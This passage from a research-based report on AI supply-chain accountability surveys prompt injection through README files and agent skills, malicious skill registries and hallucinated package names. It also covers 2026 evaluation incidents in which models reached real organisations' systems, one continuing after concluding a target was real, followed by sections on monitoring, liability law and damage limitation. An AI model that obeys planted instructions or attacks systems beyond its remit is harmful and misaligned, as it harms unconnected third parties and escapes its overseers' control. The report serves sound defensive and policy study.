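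In *You Told Me to Do It*, Kao, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how readily an agent follows instructions planted in documentation. They collected 500 README files, the introductory documents that accompany software projects, and added instructions to send a private file elsewhere. They asked an agent based on Claude Sonnet 3.7 to install the software. They counted an attempt as successful only if the private data reached an outside server, which happened in up to 85% of trials. The agent also followed links from a README to further documents, so documents can have transitive dependencies of their own.

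Those results are for a model from early 2025 and should not be read as rates for current models. Kao and colleagues also tested four other models in a simulation, where between 46% and 79% of attempts led the model to call a function that would have leaked data. These models are also old, and the simulation did not measure whether any data would have got out.

Fifteen people each read three of the altered files, and none identified the planted instructions as suspicious. However, their task was to improve the documents' clarity, so the result applies to ordinary reading and may not hold for a security review.

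### What skill registries contain

Liu and colleagues carried out the first large search for malicious skills. In January 2026 they collected 98,380 skills from two community registries, neither of which vetted its entries. An automated scan of the code and instructions flagged 4,287 as suspicious. The researchers ran each flagged skill in an isolated environment that contained fake passwords and recorded what the skill did. Two researchers then independently reviewed the remaining 762 skills and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of those collected. The registries removed all 157.

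The count is a lower bound. The researchers rechecked 413 of the 4,130 suspicious skills they had not confirmed as attacks, and classed 1.9% as attacks they had missed. At that rate, the 4,130 would include about 78 attacks missing from the count. Most of the rechecked skills contained code that had not activated during the 60-second test, so their status is uncertain. The researchers did no further testing on the 94,093 skills that passed the first scan.

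Other counts of malicious skills vary widely. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found 83 in a random sample from one registry. *MalSkills* (2026) searched seven registries and confirmed 400, of which 262 were in three registries that claimed to have security checks. *SKILLLITE* (2026) cites Cisco's finding of over 800 in the ClawHub registry.

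| Source | Skills examined | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 from two registries | 157 | 0.16% |
| Chen and colleagues | 17,022 sampled from SkillsMP | 83 | 0.49% |
| *MalSkills* | About 150,000 from seven registries | 400 | About 0.27% |
| Cisco, cited in *SKILLLITE* | ClawHub | Over 800 | About 20% |

Cisco's percentage implies that ClawHub held only about 4,000 skills at the time. By March 2026 it listed 48,682, and 800 would be 1.6% of that. A few attackers can also account for most of the malicious skills counted. Liu and colleagues attributed 54.1% of theirs to a single actor, and *MalSkillBench* (2026), which analysed 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, found that most came from a few large campaigns. The share of malicious skills in a registry is therefore a poor measure of how likely a user is to install one, which also depends on how often people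 download each skill.

Malicious skills, unlike malicious packages, usually have their harmful part outside the executable code. Liu and colleagues found 84.2% of the problems they catalogued in SKILL.md files and only 8.5% in executable code, so a scanner that examines only code would miss most of them.

### Flaws that are present and flaws that an agent reaches

In *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) examined unintentional flaws in all 48,682 ClawHub skills. The tools they used could determine exact dependency versions for 3,128 skills, and about half of these (1,555) relied on a version with a known flaw. In 78.3% of the affected skills, at least one such flaw was already public when the author published the skill. Six months later, 88.7% of the flaws whose status the researchers could check were still there.

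But the researchers judged that an agent's input could reach the flawed function in only 47 of the 1,555 skills, or 3.0%. This is a stronger form of the earlier objection about code that never runs. Mistakes in the skills' own code were rarer but more serious. The researchers confirmed that such a mistake could let outside text run as a command in 315 skills. In an isolated environment, they could exploit 21 of the 22 flaws of this general kind that they tried, but none of the 14 dependency flaws.

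They also gave a working agent 200 skills that their scanner had flagged, and planted harmless test commands in the material the agent processed. The agent ran the planted command with 97 of the skills (48.5%). The command took effect through a flaw in the skill with only 10 (5.0%). In nearly all the other cases, the agent had copied the planted text into its own command line, which ran it before the skill started. More than half of the 97 skills had no confirmed flaw, so repairing skills would not have prevented most of these failures.

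The agent used gpt-4o-mini, an old and small model, so 48.5% is a poor guide to current products. The distinction between the two routes should last longer, because it depends on both the model and how the host runs commands.

An agent can also turn a harmless programming habit into a leak. Programmers often print values while testing code and may forget to remove the print statement. In an ordinary program, a printed password might sit in a log that few people can open. An agent's host adds whatever a skill prints to the text that the model reads, so the password could turn up in a later answer or tool request. Chen and colleagues tested their 17,022 sampled skills, partly by running them with fake credentials, and found that 520 (3.1%) exposed credentials in some way. Of these, 437 did so because of programmers' carelessness, and the other 83 were the malicious skills in the table. Printed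 messages accounted for 73.5% of the problems in the careless group.

Li and colleagues looked for the same mistake in ClawHub and found far less of it. They confirmed 22 cases and estimated about 125 more. The difference may come from the registries or from the methods. Li's team read the code, while Chen's team also ran it, which can reveal secrets that appear only at run time.

When a developer corrects a skill, existing copies keep the error. Chen's team found credentials in more than 50 independent copies after developers had removed them from their own repositories. The owner of a credential can cancel it to make the leaked copies useless, but nobody can disable a flawed instruction this way.

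### Package names that models invent

A programming agent that chooses its own packages may try to install one that doesn't exist. The installation fails with little harm if the name is unregistered, but if somebody has registered a malicious package under that name, the agent installs it.

In the best-known measurement, Spracklen and colleagues tested 16 models released between mid-2023 and mid-2024. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models named did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) put the same programming questions to five newer models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2) and checked the package names in their answers against the live registries. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package mentions were invented, and DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model, did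 about as well as the others.

The improvement is therefore mostly among open models. The best commercial model in the older study had a rate of 3.59%, almost the same as that of the best newer one. Small models can still do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, some with fewer than two billion parameters, and 24.7% of the Python packages they named did not exist. Giving the models relevant reference material reduced this to 11.5%.

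These rates depend on the method. Churilov earlier reported 4.6% to 6.1% for the same five models because he had used outdated package lists and counted some correct code as wrong. The questions were also public before the newer models came out, so those models may have trained on them.

An invented name is dangerous only if somebody registers it. Within six months, people had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names (about 1%). At least one of these packages contained malware, and Churilov did not inspect most of the others. If 5% of package mentions are invented and people register 1% of those names, about one mention in 2,000 leads to a package registered after a model invented its name. This estimate assumes that people are no more likely to register the names models invent most often than the others. Attackers would have good reason to prefer those names, though, and all five models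 invented 104 of the same names.

The study did not test agents that can look up a package before installing it. A lookup would prevent failed installations, but it would not help much against an attacker who has already registered the package's name, because the lookup would find the attacker's package.

### Agents that reached other people's systems

Third-party components can put an agent's operator at risk, but the agent can also put organisations with no connection to its operator at risk by acting on their systems. This happened several times in 2026 while companies were testing how well their models could carry out cyberattacks.

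In July, OpenAI models in a cyber evaluation escaped from a test environment that was supposed to be isolated and entered Hugging Face's systems. According to OpenAI's incident report, the attack took place from July 11 to 13. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. Four days later, OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. On July 21, it disclosed that they had escaped through a previously unknown software flaw.

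The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company's models gained unauthorised access to three organisations. Anthropic was the second major AI company within a month to report such a case (Nolan, 2026).

Irregular, a contractor that tests models for several AI companies, ran the environment. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were connected, which neither company knew. Anthropic calls this a misconfiguration and a misunderstanding between the two companies. The models ran without the protections that Anthropic puts on its released products, because the tests were meant to measure what the models could do.

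In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. It wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but continued. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, which stayed available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used that company's credentials to get further into its systems. Mythos 5 had wrongly concluded that it was not on the real internet. In the third case, an unreleased research model broke into another organisation and stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

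Anthropic considers it a possible sign of progress that the newest model stopped, but cautions that the three cases were not a controlled comparison. The models faced different targets and different evidence, so the difference in their behavior may be unrelated to the order of their release.

The earliest of these incidents happened in April. Anthropic began its review on July 23 and identified all three cases by the next day. It notified Irregular and tried to notify the affected organisations on July 27, then published its account on July 30. PyPI's automatic security systems had removed the malicious package, but the two organisations that Anthropic reached first had not noticed the intrusions. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 entered outside systems in January. Anthropic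 found this in August and disclosed it in September, after searching about 481 million transcripts.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that one of the scenarios went wrong because Irregular's engineers picked a company name they believed was fictional, and their check missed a little-known website with the same name. The scenario affected several of Irregular's customers, and Irregular says these customers' later disclosures all concern the same underlying problem.

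The two accounts differ in emphasis. Anthropic says its prompt set no limits on where the model could look for its target. Irregular says the models received the target's address inside the simulation and nobody instructed them to go outside it. Both can be true, since telling a model where something is does not forbid it to look elsewhere. Anthropic also considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in its models' values or goals. Both companies have an interest in how people assign blame, and Anthropic said at the end of August that it was planning a review with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

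According to ComplexDiscovery, Meta confirmed a similar case in which a misconfiguration by its evaluator gave the model Muse Spark 1.1 internet access, and the model exploited a weakness at an unnamed company. Meta has not confirmed a press report that the model also changed that company's internal systems.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a case in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during testing by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute, which reported the case on August 4, had deliberately given the model internet access. A mistaken belief that the model was isolated therefore does not explain every case.

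### Do logs and permissions solve the problem?

One argument against the claim that agents make systems more opaque is that their actions leave records. A host can save every tool request, with its inputs and result. The developer of the hospital agent can then list every tool it used yesterday, whereas she may never learn which data trained the language model inside it. Anthropic's first review supports this argument. Once its staff knew what to look for, they searched the records of 141,006 test runs and found the three incidents within about a day.

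The same case shows that logs are of little use until someone reads them, since some of those records had existed since April. Only six of the runs involved unauthorised access, so a monitor that wrongly flagged 1% of the others would have raised about 1,410 false alarms. Irregular says that existing tools have a far higher false alarm rate on its tests, because they flag most of what a model is supposed to do in a simulated attack. An agent that books blood tests should be much easier to monitor, because hardly any of its ordinary work resembles an attack.

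A log also covers only the operator's own system. It can show that the agent sent a query to the pharmacy's server and got an answer, but not which model, database or other supplier produced the answer. It records which tool the model chose, but not reliably why. If the model chose the pharmacy because of a sentence in a tool description, the developer can find that out only if she saved the description as it was that day.

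Narrower permissions prevent some harm even when nobody understands the agent's choices. When Li and colleagues stopped their agent from passing whole command lines to the operating system and let it run only one named program at a time, the planted commands took effect with 10 of the 97 skills. In a repeat test with the original permissions, they took effect with 92. One of the agents that Kao and colleagues tested tried to send out the private file but failed because its environment blocked outgoing traffic.

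Permissions can also restore the developer's list of components. If the hospital agent may use only the laboratory's server, the pharmacy's server and the hospital calendar, she knows every possible tool supplier before the agent runs. The agent then can't look for another laboratory when the first one is full, although she built it partly to do that. She still does not control the text that the three servers return.

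A limit also has to be enforced. In the tests at Irregular, "no internet access" would have been an effective limit, and it was in Anthropic's prompt, but no one had checked that the machines blocked access.

Both remedies are available mainly to the agent's operator, here the developer, who can read her logs and narrow her agent's permissions. An outside organisation that the agent reaches by mistake can do neither. The security company whose scanner installed Mythos 5's package had no contract with Anthropic or Irregular, and no access to the records that would have identified the package's author.

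## Who is responsible when no one sees the whole

A contract with Anthropic would have given that security company someone to complain to, but contracts do not always settle who should be held responsible for a harm. Suppose a European bank buys access to a hosted language model through a reseller and uses it to estimate loan applicants' incomes from their bank statements. The provider updates the model and announces the change, but the reseller does not pass the announcement on. The new version reads most statements better but overlooks irregular payments, and the bank's tests include no self-employed applicants. Over six weeks, the bank refuses 300 self-employed people whom it would have accepted before.

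The bank never saw the announcement. The reseller did, but it did not know what the bank used the model for, and the provider never saw a loan application.

### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson, in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), called this kind of difficulty the problem of many hands. He was writing about governments, where so many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, gives the usual conditions for individual responsibility, and with them the problem can be set out as an argument:

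1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if her actions or omissions helped cause it, and she did not act under compulsion or in ignorance.
2. Many people contributed to the outcome, and none of them brought about the whole of it.
3. Each can therefore say that her part was too small, that she did not know what the others were doing, or that she had no real choice.
4. So nobody is responsible for the outcome, although people's decisions produced it.

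The excuses in the third step are weaker than they look. Whether someone's part was too small depends on how we describe the outcome. After an oil spill, perhaps no individual caused "the environmental harm", but somebody failed to take the usual safety precautions when drilling the well. Ignorance is not always an excuse either. Thompson argues that some faults are so common in organisations that a competent official should expect them and take precautions, even if she cannot predict which subordinate will make which mistake. The bank did not know about this update, but hosted models change often enough that it should have expected one.

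Lack of control is a better excuse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that it makes no sense to blame someone for an accident she could not have avoided. The bank could not restore the old model, so control was dispersed in the sense defined earlier. But the bank could have stopped using the new model if it had noticed the problem.

Thompson concedes that these replies do not fully solve the problem. Even after an investigator has found every fault, the harm may seem out of proportion to all of them combined. An announcement that nobody forwarded and incomplete tests are small failings compared with 300 wrongly refused loans.

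People often blame whoever is in charge, or the organisation as a whole. In 1980 Thompson argued that both distort the idea of responsibility. In 2014 he accepted that courts may need to fine organisations, but he objected to holding only organisations responsible, because this treats all their members alike, regardless of how much each contributed. Leaders who publicly "take responsibility" seldom suffer much for it, at least in politics, and the gesture often ends the search for anyone else responsible.

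Thompson proposes appointing particular people, in advance, to watch for and correct defects in how an organisation works. If they neglect this duty, they can clearly be blamed for that neglect, even if many others contributed to the eventual failure. He also argues that people investigating past failures should name who did what, so that reformers know where to start the redesign. He criticises the commission on the attacks of September 11, 2001, for declining to do so. It blamed a general "failure of imagination", which didn't show which offices needed to change.

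This remedy works best where somebody has authority over the whole organisation. The bank, the reseller and the model provider have no common superior who could appoint such a person, so the task falls to legislators and regulators.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing in 1996. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-authored, returns to her four barriers to accountability: many hands, treating bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer as if it were a moral agent, and the software industry's claiming ownership of its products while refusing liability for them. The last three can arise even when everyone knows exactly what happened. For example, a bank clerk who tells an applicant that "the system declined it" may know who chose the system.

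Cooper and colleagues also separate blame from accountability. They follow the political scientist Mark Bovens in defining accountability as a relationship in which one party must explain itself to another, which can question, judge and perhaps punish it. Any such arrangement has to settle who is accountable to whom, for what and under which circumstances. The accountable party need not be the one at fault. A society may choose a party because it can pay, can explain what happened, or holds a particular position in a hierarchy. The bank might therefore have to answer to its applicants even if the provider was more to blame.

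### The accountability horizon

In the 1990s a software company might have combined other people's modules into one finished product. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, argue that the problem of many hands has since changed, because many components now run as services that their makers still control. Even a home thermostat may rely on a national weather service, which relies on thermometers that other people own.

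The accountability horizon is the point beyond which a party cannot see who else is involved. Cobbe and colleagues put it only one or two steps away for most parties. The bank knows its reseller and probably the model's provider, but not the companies that supplied the provider's training data. The provider knows the reseller but may never have heard of the bank. The horizon can also move, because a service, like an agent, may use different suppliers for different requests.

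This is a serious problem for any law that relies on risk assessment. Assessing the risk of the bank's system requires the provider's knowledge of how it built and tested the model, and the bank's knowledge of what sort of people apply for its loans. Cobbe and colleagues conclude that often nobody knows enough about both the model and the applicants, or has enough control over both, to assess the risk reliably.

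Providers benefit from some of the uncertainty. Their standard contracts, which small customers must accept or leave, often let them change or withdraw a service at will while disclaiming responsibility for what customers do with it. In European data protection law, a controller decides how and why to use personal data and bears most of the legal duties, while a processor only follows the controller's instructions. AI providers generally claim to be processors. Cobbe and colleagues doubt this where a provider uses customers' data to improve its own service. The EU's Court of Justice looks at the facts as well as the contract, but the facts matter only once someone brings a case or starts an investigation. This part of their paper rests on contracts and legal analysis, and they do not measure how often providers escape liability.

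Proposals to help companies see further along the supply chain include requiring AI providers to learn who their customers are, as banks must, and tracking data as it moves between companies. Checking customers' identities would let a provider see only another step or two. A model provider that checked a reseller, for example, would still have to rely on the reseller to check the bank it sells to.

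### What happens to an explanation on the way down

An applicant the bank refuses may ask why. If the bank cannot see into its suppliers' models, it has to base its answer partly on what the suppliers tell it. Hopkins and colleagues tested how accurate such an answer would be.

They used local explanations, which estimate how much a model's output would change if one of its inputs changed slightly. Suppose the bank's loan score uses an applicant's income directly and also uses an affordability rating from a supplier. An extra €1,000 of income raises the score by 0.5 points directly. It also raises the rating by 2 points, and each of those raises the score by 0.3. The full effect is

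0.5 + (0.3 × 2) = 1.1 points.

The bank can measure the 0.5 and the 0.3 itself, but it gets the 2 from the supplier. If the supplier wrongly estimates it as 1, the bank will calculate 0.8 and tell the applicant that income matters less than it does. The supplier may also have built its estimate from its own suppliers' estimates, so errors can multiply. If five estimates are each 10% too high, their product is about 61% too high, because 1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61.

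Hopkins and colleagues proved a limit on the average squared error for a simple chain of d models. In simplified notation it is

aᵈ⁻¹e + b(1 + a + … + aᵈ⁻²),

where e is the error in the explanation of the model furthest upstream, and a and b depend on how sensitive the models are and how noisy each estimate is. If a = 2 and both b and e are 1, the limit is 1, 3, 7 and 15 for chains of one, two, three and four models. They also show that the limit is tight, so some chains do reach it. But the limit grows exponentially only if a is greater than 1. If a is 0.5, it never exceeds 2, however long the chain becomes.

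They then simulated chains of small neural networks in which every model had the same number of suppliers. They ran 50 trials, each with 100 invented cases, and compared two explanations of every result. One came from testing the whole chain directly as a single model. The other combined each supplier's explanation of its own part. The two explanations pointed in increasingly different directions as the chain grew longer and as each model had more suppliers. The combined explanations also tended to overstate how far a person would have to change her circumstances to get a different decision, so an applicant who followed the bank's advice could put in more effort than she needed to.

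The simulation used synthetic data with 12 numerical features, so it does not show how large the errors would be for a real bank. With a hosted language model, a "slight change" to a bank statement is also harder to define, because the input is text.

Hopkins and colleagues conclude that legislators who impose a duty to explain decisions must either keep supply chains short and narrow or require every supplier's explanation to be very accurate, with stricter standards for larger chains. The bank could instead test the whole chain itself by submitting many slightly altered applications. This can take hundreds or thousands of requests for each explanation, and the researchers assume most firms would avoid the cost. However, for a decision as important as a loan, a regulator could reasonably expect the bank to pay it, at least when an applicant disputes the result.

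The European Court of Justice has dealt with part of this problem. In 2023 it ruled on SCHUFA, a German agency that sells credit scores to lenders. The court held that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision about a person if the lender relies heavily on it. One reason was that lenders often could not explain the score, so a duty to explain that fell only on them would leave applicants without an answer. In a 2025 case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, another credit agency, the court held that the person is entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the agency actually used, and that a complicated formula is not enough. These rulings suit an agency that scores applicants itself better than they suit a general-purpose model that only reads documents on a bank's instructions before the bank makes the decision.

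### A public map of the AI industry

Regulators could help by finding out who depends on whom. Cen's project to chart the AI industry from public sources was at an early stage when she described it in 2025, but it has since produced a dataset covering about 9,700 organisations. For *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) searched Google for news about 36 companies and research groups that make AI models, month by month from November 2022 to October 2026. They then used a language model to extract relationships, such as investments, partnerships and the supply of chips, from more than 13,000 of the documents they found. For most of their analysis, they dropped organisations that appeared only once or twice, which left 4,520 organisations and 37,472 links.

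Google has the most links in the main ranking (1,345), followed by NVIDIA, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. In a ranking by who supplies whom, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer TSMC is furthest upstream, followed by other chip and computing companies, while government bodies and business customers such as Uber and Salesforce are near the downstream end.

A few companies account for most of the links. The table's last column gives the number of equally connected companies that would produce the same concentration.

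| Part of the network | Companies | Share of links held by the top 10% | Equivalent number of equal companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| All company relationships | 3,677 | 80.0% | 51.0 |
| Chips and computing | 740 | 85.5% | 18.4 |
| Data | 559 | 71.1% | 38.2 |
| Models | 1,204 | 84.6% | 27.6 |

The evidence that concentration is rising is mixed, although Cen and colleagues conclude that it is. The top tenth's share of links has grown since late 2023, but the equivalent number of equal companies has also risen, which normally means concentration is falling. That number tends to rise as more companies enter the data, so it is not conclusive either.

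To find chokepoints, the team divided the network into groups of organisations that mostly deal with one another, then counted each organisation's links to other groups. Google, OpenAI and Microsoft have the most. In chips and computing, NVIDIA leads with 165, followed by AMD with 48. This method identifies companies whose failure could affect many parts of the industry. But a supplier is a chokepoint when its customers can't go elsewhere, which the method does not measure. TSMC, for example, ranks only eighth in chips and computing, with 27 links, although it makes NVIDIA's most advanced chips and NVIDIA could not quickly replace it.

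The links also represent publicly reported relationships, not the amount of business involved, so a small pilot project can count as much as a contract worth billions. When the researchers checked 50 relationships by hand, 45 were correct in every detail, four had sources they could no longer check, and one had the wrong status. So the extraction seems fairly reliable, but an accurate record of a press release can still be misleading. Reports of NVIDIA's investment in OpenAI in February 2026 gave figures from about $20 billion to $100 billion. The dataset also records each relationship as it stood when the document appeared. One chart in the paper shows both Microsoft with exclusive access to OpenAI's technology and Google Cloud offering OpenAI's models.

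The map's most important omission is private contracts. It would probably not show that the bank buys from the reseller, since neither has much reason to announce it. It also would not show who must warn whom about a change, or who pays if something goes wrong. Most paywalled sites and sources in other languages are missing, and coverage is best close to the 36 model makers where the search started. The map is therefore more useful to a competition authority deciding which companies to investigate than to an applicant who wants to know which model read her bank statement.

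### Who must tell whom what

Authorities can demand information that companies would not publish. The EU has four main laws that affect these supply chains. The AI Act regulates AI models and systems, and the Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for software and connected devices. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers the technology that financial firms rely on, and the revised Product Liability Directive governs compensation for people harmed by defective products. The US federal government influences software suppliers mainly through what it buys.

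| Rule | Who must tell | Whom | What | From |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, general-purpose models | The model's provider | Firms that build the model into their own systems | Its capabilities, its limits and how to integrate it | August 2, 2025 |
| AI Act, high-risk systems such as credit scoring | The system's provider | The organisation using it | Instructions, including accuracy and known risks | December 2, 2027 |
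| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | The product's manufacturer | National and EU cybersecurity bodies, and affected users | Flaws that attackers are exploiting, and severe incidents | September 11, 2026 |
| Cyber Resilience Act, other duties | The product's manufacturer | Market authorities, on request | Technical records, including an SBOM | December 11, 2027 |
| DORA | The financial firm | Its supervisor | A register of its technology contracts, and major incidents | January 17, 2025 |
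| Product Liability Directive | The company that the injured person sues | The injured person, if a court orders it | Relevant evidence about the product | Products sold after December 9, 2026 |
| US federal purchasing policy | The software supplier | The agency buying the software | Whatever security information the agency requires | January 2026 |

The AI Act's duties for high-risk uses such as credit scoring were originally due to start in August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports the amendment that postponed them, so in December 2026 the Act's rules for credit-scoring systems do not yet bind anyone. The bank can still expect documentation about the language model, which the model's provider must keep up to date, but a reseller that only passes requests along has no clear duty to forward it.

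When the high-risk rules apply, a firm that turns a general-purpose system into a credit-scoring system will take on the duties of its provider. Cobbe and colleagues criticised this approach in the draft Act because it makes the downstream firm vouch for training it neither saw nor controlled. The final Act addresses part of the criticism by requiring the original provider to cooperate and share the necessary information. However, the original provider can avoid that duty by clearly stating, for example in its terms of service, that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The downstream firm could then be in the same position as under the draft.

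The Cyber Resilience Act would do little for the bank, because it covers products and the remote services they need to work, but generally not online services sold on their own. The manufacturer of a covered product must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in it. From December 2027, a manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component must also tell the component's maintainer. The required SBOM only has to list top-level dependencies, which would have left out Log4j in many of the products that contained it.

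DORA reaches further along the supply chain than the other laws. A bank stays fully responsible for its legal duties whatever it outsources. Its contracts must cover matters such as the supplier's help during an incident. For critical or important functions, the contracts must also include inspection rights and a plan for leaving the supplier, and the bank's register must list the subcontractors that the service effectively depends on. If loan decisions count as important, the bank should know which company runs its reseller's model. European supervisors can directly oversee suppliers that much of the financial sector relies on. They named the first 19 in November 2025, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

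The Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and makes both the manufacturer and the maker of a defective component liable. A court can presume that a product was defective if its technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely. A patient injured because the transcription app recorded the wrong dose could use these rules against the app's developer and the language model's maker. The bank's applicants could not, because the Directive covers injury, property damage and lost data, but not purely financial losses such as the extra cost of a loan elsewhere. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability that might have helped them, but dropped it in 2025. They must rely mostly on data protection law and national negligence and contract law.

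US policy has moved towards letting each federal agency decide what to require of software producers. Agencies used to be required to get a signed statement from producers confirming that they followed secure development practices. In January 2026 the White House's Office of Management and Budget withdrew this general requirement. Agencies now set requirements according to the risk and may still ask for the statement or for an SBOM. The policy doesn't give private companies a right to the same information, so they would have to negotiate one.

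### Who should pay

Suppose the 300 refusals cost the applicants €2,000 each, or €600,000 in all, and no existing rule determines who must compensate them. Legislators could choose among three broad answers.

One approach is to put liability on whoever could have prevented the harm most cheaply, as the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). This gives the strongest incentive to the party best able to act on it. It also fits Thompson's view that people should answer for what they contributed to, and Cobbe and colleagues' warning that accountability aimed at the wrong party achieves little. If the bank could have caught the fault by testing the model on self-employed applicants for €10,000, and the provider could have caught it with a broader test costing €40,000, the bank should pay for the harm.

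But if 50 banks use the same model, their tests together cost €500,000, and a single test by the provider is a much cheaper precaution. The right answer therefore depends on how many other customers the provider has, which the bank cannot see and the applicant certainly cannot. The reseller could have forwarded the announcement for almost nothing, but that would have prevented the harm only if the bank had then run its test. An applicant would have to establish all of this before knowing whom to sue.

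A simpler rule makes the party that deals directly with the user liable. The applicant knows the bank, the bank has the records of her application, and banks can usually pay. The bank also chose the reseller and decided how much to rely on the model. In theory it can recover any damages it pays through its contracts, and the threat of liability would encourage it to insist on better terms.

This rule is weak because the provider may refuse to negotiate. If its standard terms exclude liability, the bank bears the whole loss, and the provider has little reason to spend €40,000 on a test that would help 50 banks. A single bank may not have enough influence to change the terms. The rule works even less well when the party dealing with the user is a three-person start-up, which may go bankrupt before it has compensated anybody.

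Under joint liability, the applicant could claim her whole loss from any one of the bank, the reseller or the provider, and the three would then divide it among themselves. Suppose a court put half the responsibility on the bank, 30% on the provider and 20% on the reseller. The bank would bear €300,000, the provider €180,000 and the reseller €120,000. If the reseller were bankrupt, the other two would cover its share. The Product Liability Directive uses joint liability for the harms it covers, so the other companies, not the injured person, bear the risk that one company cannot pay.

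Critics object that a rich company can end up paying for harm it contributed very little to. A model provider cannot estimate the risk of uses it cannot see, so it might raise its prices for everyone or refuse customers in sensitive fields. The threat would be worse for small suppliers and for volunteers who publish free software. The Directive partly addresses this by exempting free and open-source software that its developers supply outside commercial activity. Liability would also have the advantage of giving providers a reason to learn about customers they know nothing about.

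The best arrangement for the bank's applicants seems to be that the bank pays them first and can then recover from the reseller and the provider according to what each could have prevented. The companies, which have lawyers and records, would argue about the difficult questions of cause after the applicants had their money. This works only if standard terms cannot exclude the bank's claim and courts can presume fault against a company that fails to produce records it should have kept, much as the Directive allows when a defendant withholds evidence.

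Joint liability is easier to justify where the customer-facing company may be unable to pay or the harm is a serious injury. A patient harmed by the transcription app could be left with nothing if she could sue only its developer. The case for letting refused loan applicants sue the model's provider directly is much weaker, because a bank supervised under DORA can almost certainly pay €600,000.

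## Limiting the damage from components that cannot be verified

Compensation reaches a patient or a loan applicant only after the harm. The people who run these systems would rather prevent the harm, but they usually have to do so without knowing what all of their components do. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), by the British innovation company Plexal and the Oxford research centre GCSCC, includes a survey of 18 people from 13 organisations. Of the respondents, 78% said their organisation had only a limited or partial view of its AI supply chain. The sample is tiny, but the result fits the rest of the evidence.

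### How much control is possible without full knowledge

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who helped found cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), described a limit on control in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). This limit, the law of requisite variety, depends on how many distinct disturbances a system faces and how many distinct responses its controller has.

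Suppose an outside service can go wrong in eight ways, and the transcription app has two possible responses. The letters in the table stand for outcomes.

| Fault | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | a | b | c | d | e | f | g | h |
| Response 2 | e | f | g | h | a | b | c | d |

If the app uses response 1 for faults 1 to 4 and response 2 for the others, only a, b, c and d can occur. No other rule does better. With two responses, at least four of the eight faults must get the same one, and those four faults lead to four different outcomes. In general,

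number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses.

The app would need eight responses to guarantee a single outcome here. That is the best case, in which the app knows which fault has occurred before it responds.

The law applies only when different faults lead to different outcomes under the same response. If the app has a third response, which is to discard whatever the service returns and ask the doctor to type the note, the outcome is the same for all eight faults. The law then doesn't apply, and one response is enough. The developer doesn't need to know which fault occurred or how many are possible. Ashby gave the example of a tortoise's shell, which reduces the effect of many kinds of blows and bites to almost nothing. A fencer, by contrast, has to answer each attack with the right move.

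Blocking a component's output can protect a system even when nobody understands the component, but only against faults that have to pass through the barrier. It also stops useful output, so a doctor, for example, has to type text that the component would have produced.

### Checking the result where it is used

*End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) discusses where in a computer network to put checks against errors. Suppose a program copies a file from one machine to another. The disk, the software or the network may corrupt the file. A perfectly reliable network would remove only one of these problems, so the receiving program still has to compare the stored copy with the original, for example by using a hash. This comparison catches damage from any cause.

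"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" describes a network at MIT that checked every packet of data on each hop between machines, so programmers assumed it was reliable. One machine on the route occasionally swapped pairs of bytes while copying data internally, where no check applied. These swaps gradually corrupted the source files of an operating system, and the owners had to correct the files by hand from old printouts.

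Checks along the way can still save work. If a file has 1,000 packets and each has a 0.1% chance of damage, the whole file arrives intact only about 37% of the time. Resending only the damaged packets takes much less work than resending the whole file, but the final comparison is still necessary.

The transcription app's developer cannot verify the language model, but she can write a short program that compares each summary with the prescriptions the doctor issued at that visit. The program would catch a missing morphine dose whether the speech service, the model or a provider's filter had dropped it. However, an end-to-end check like this needs something to compare the result with. If the summary leaves out a symptom that isn't written down anywhere else, only someone who remembers the visit or listens to the recording can notice.

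### Nine ways to limit damage

| Measure | What it stops | What it costs | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
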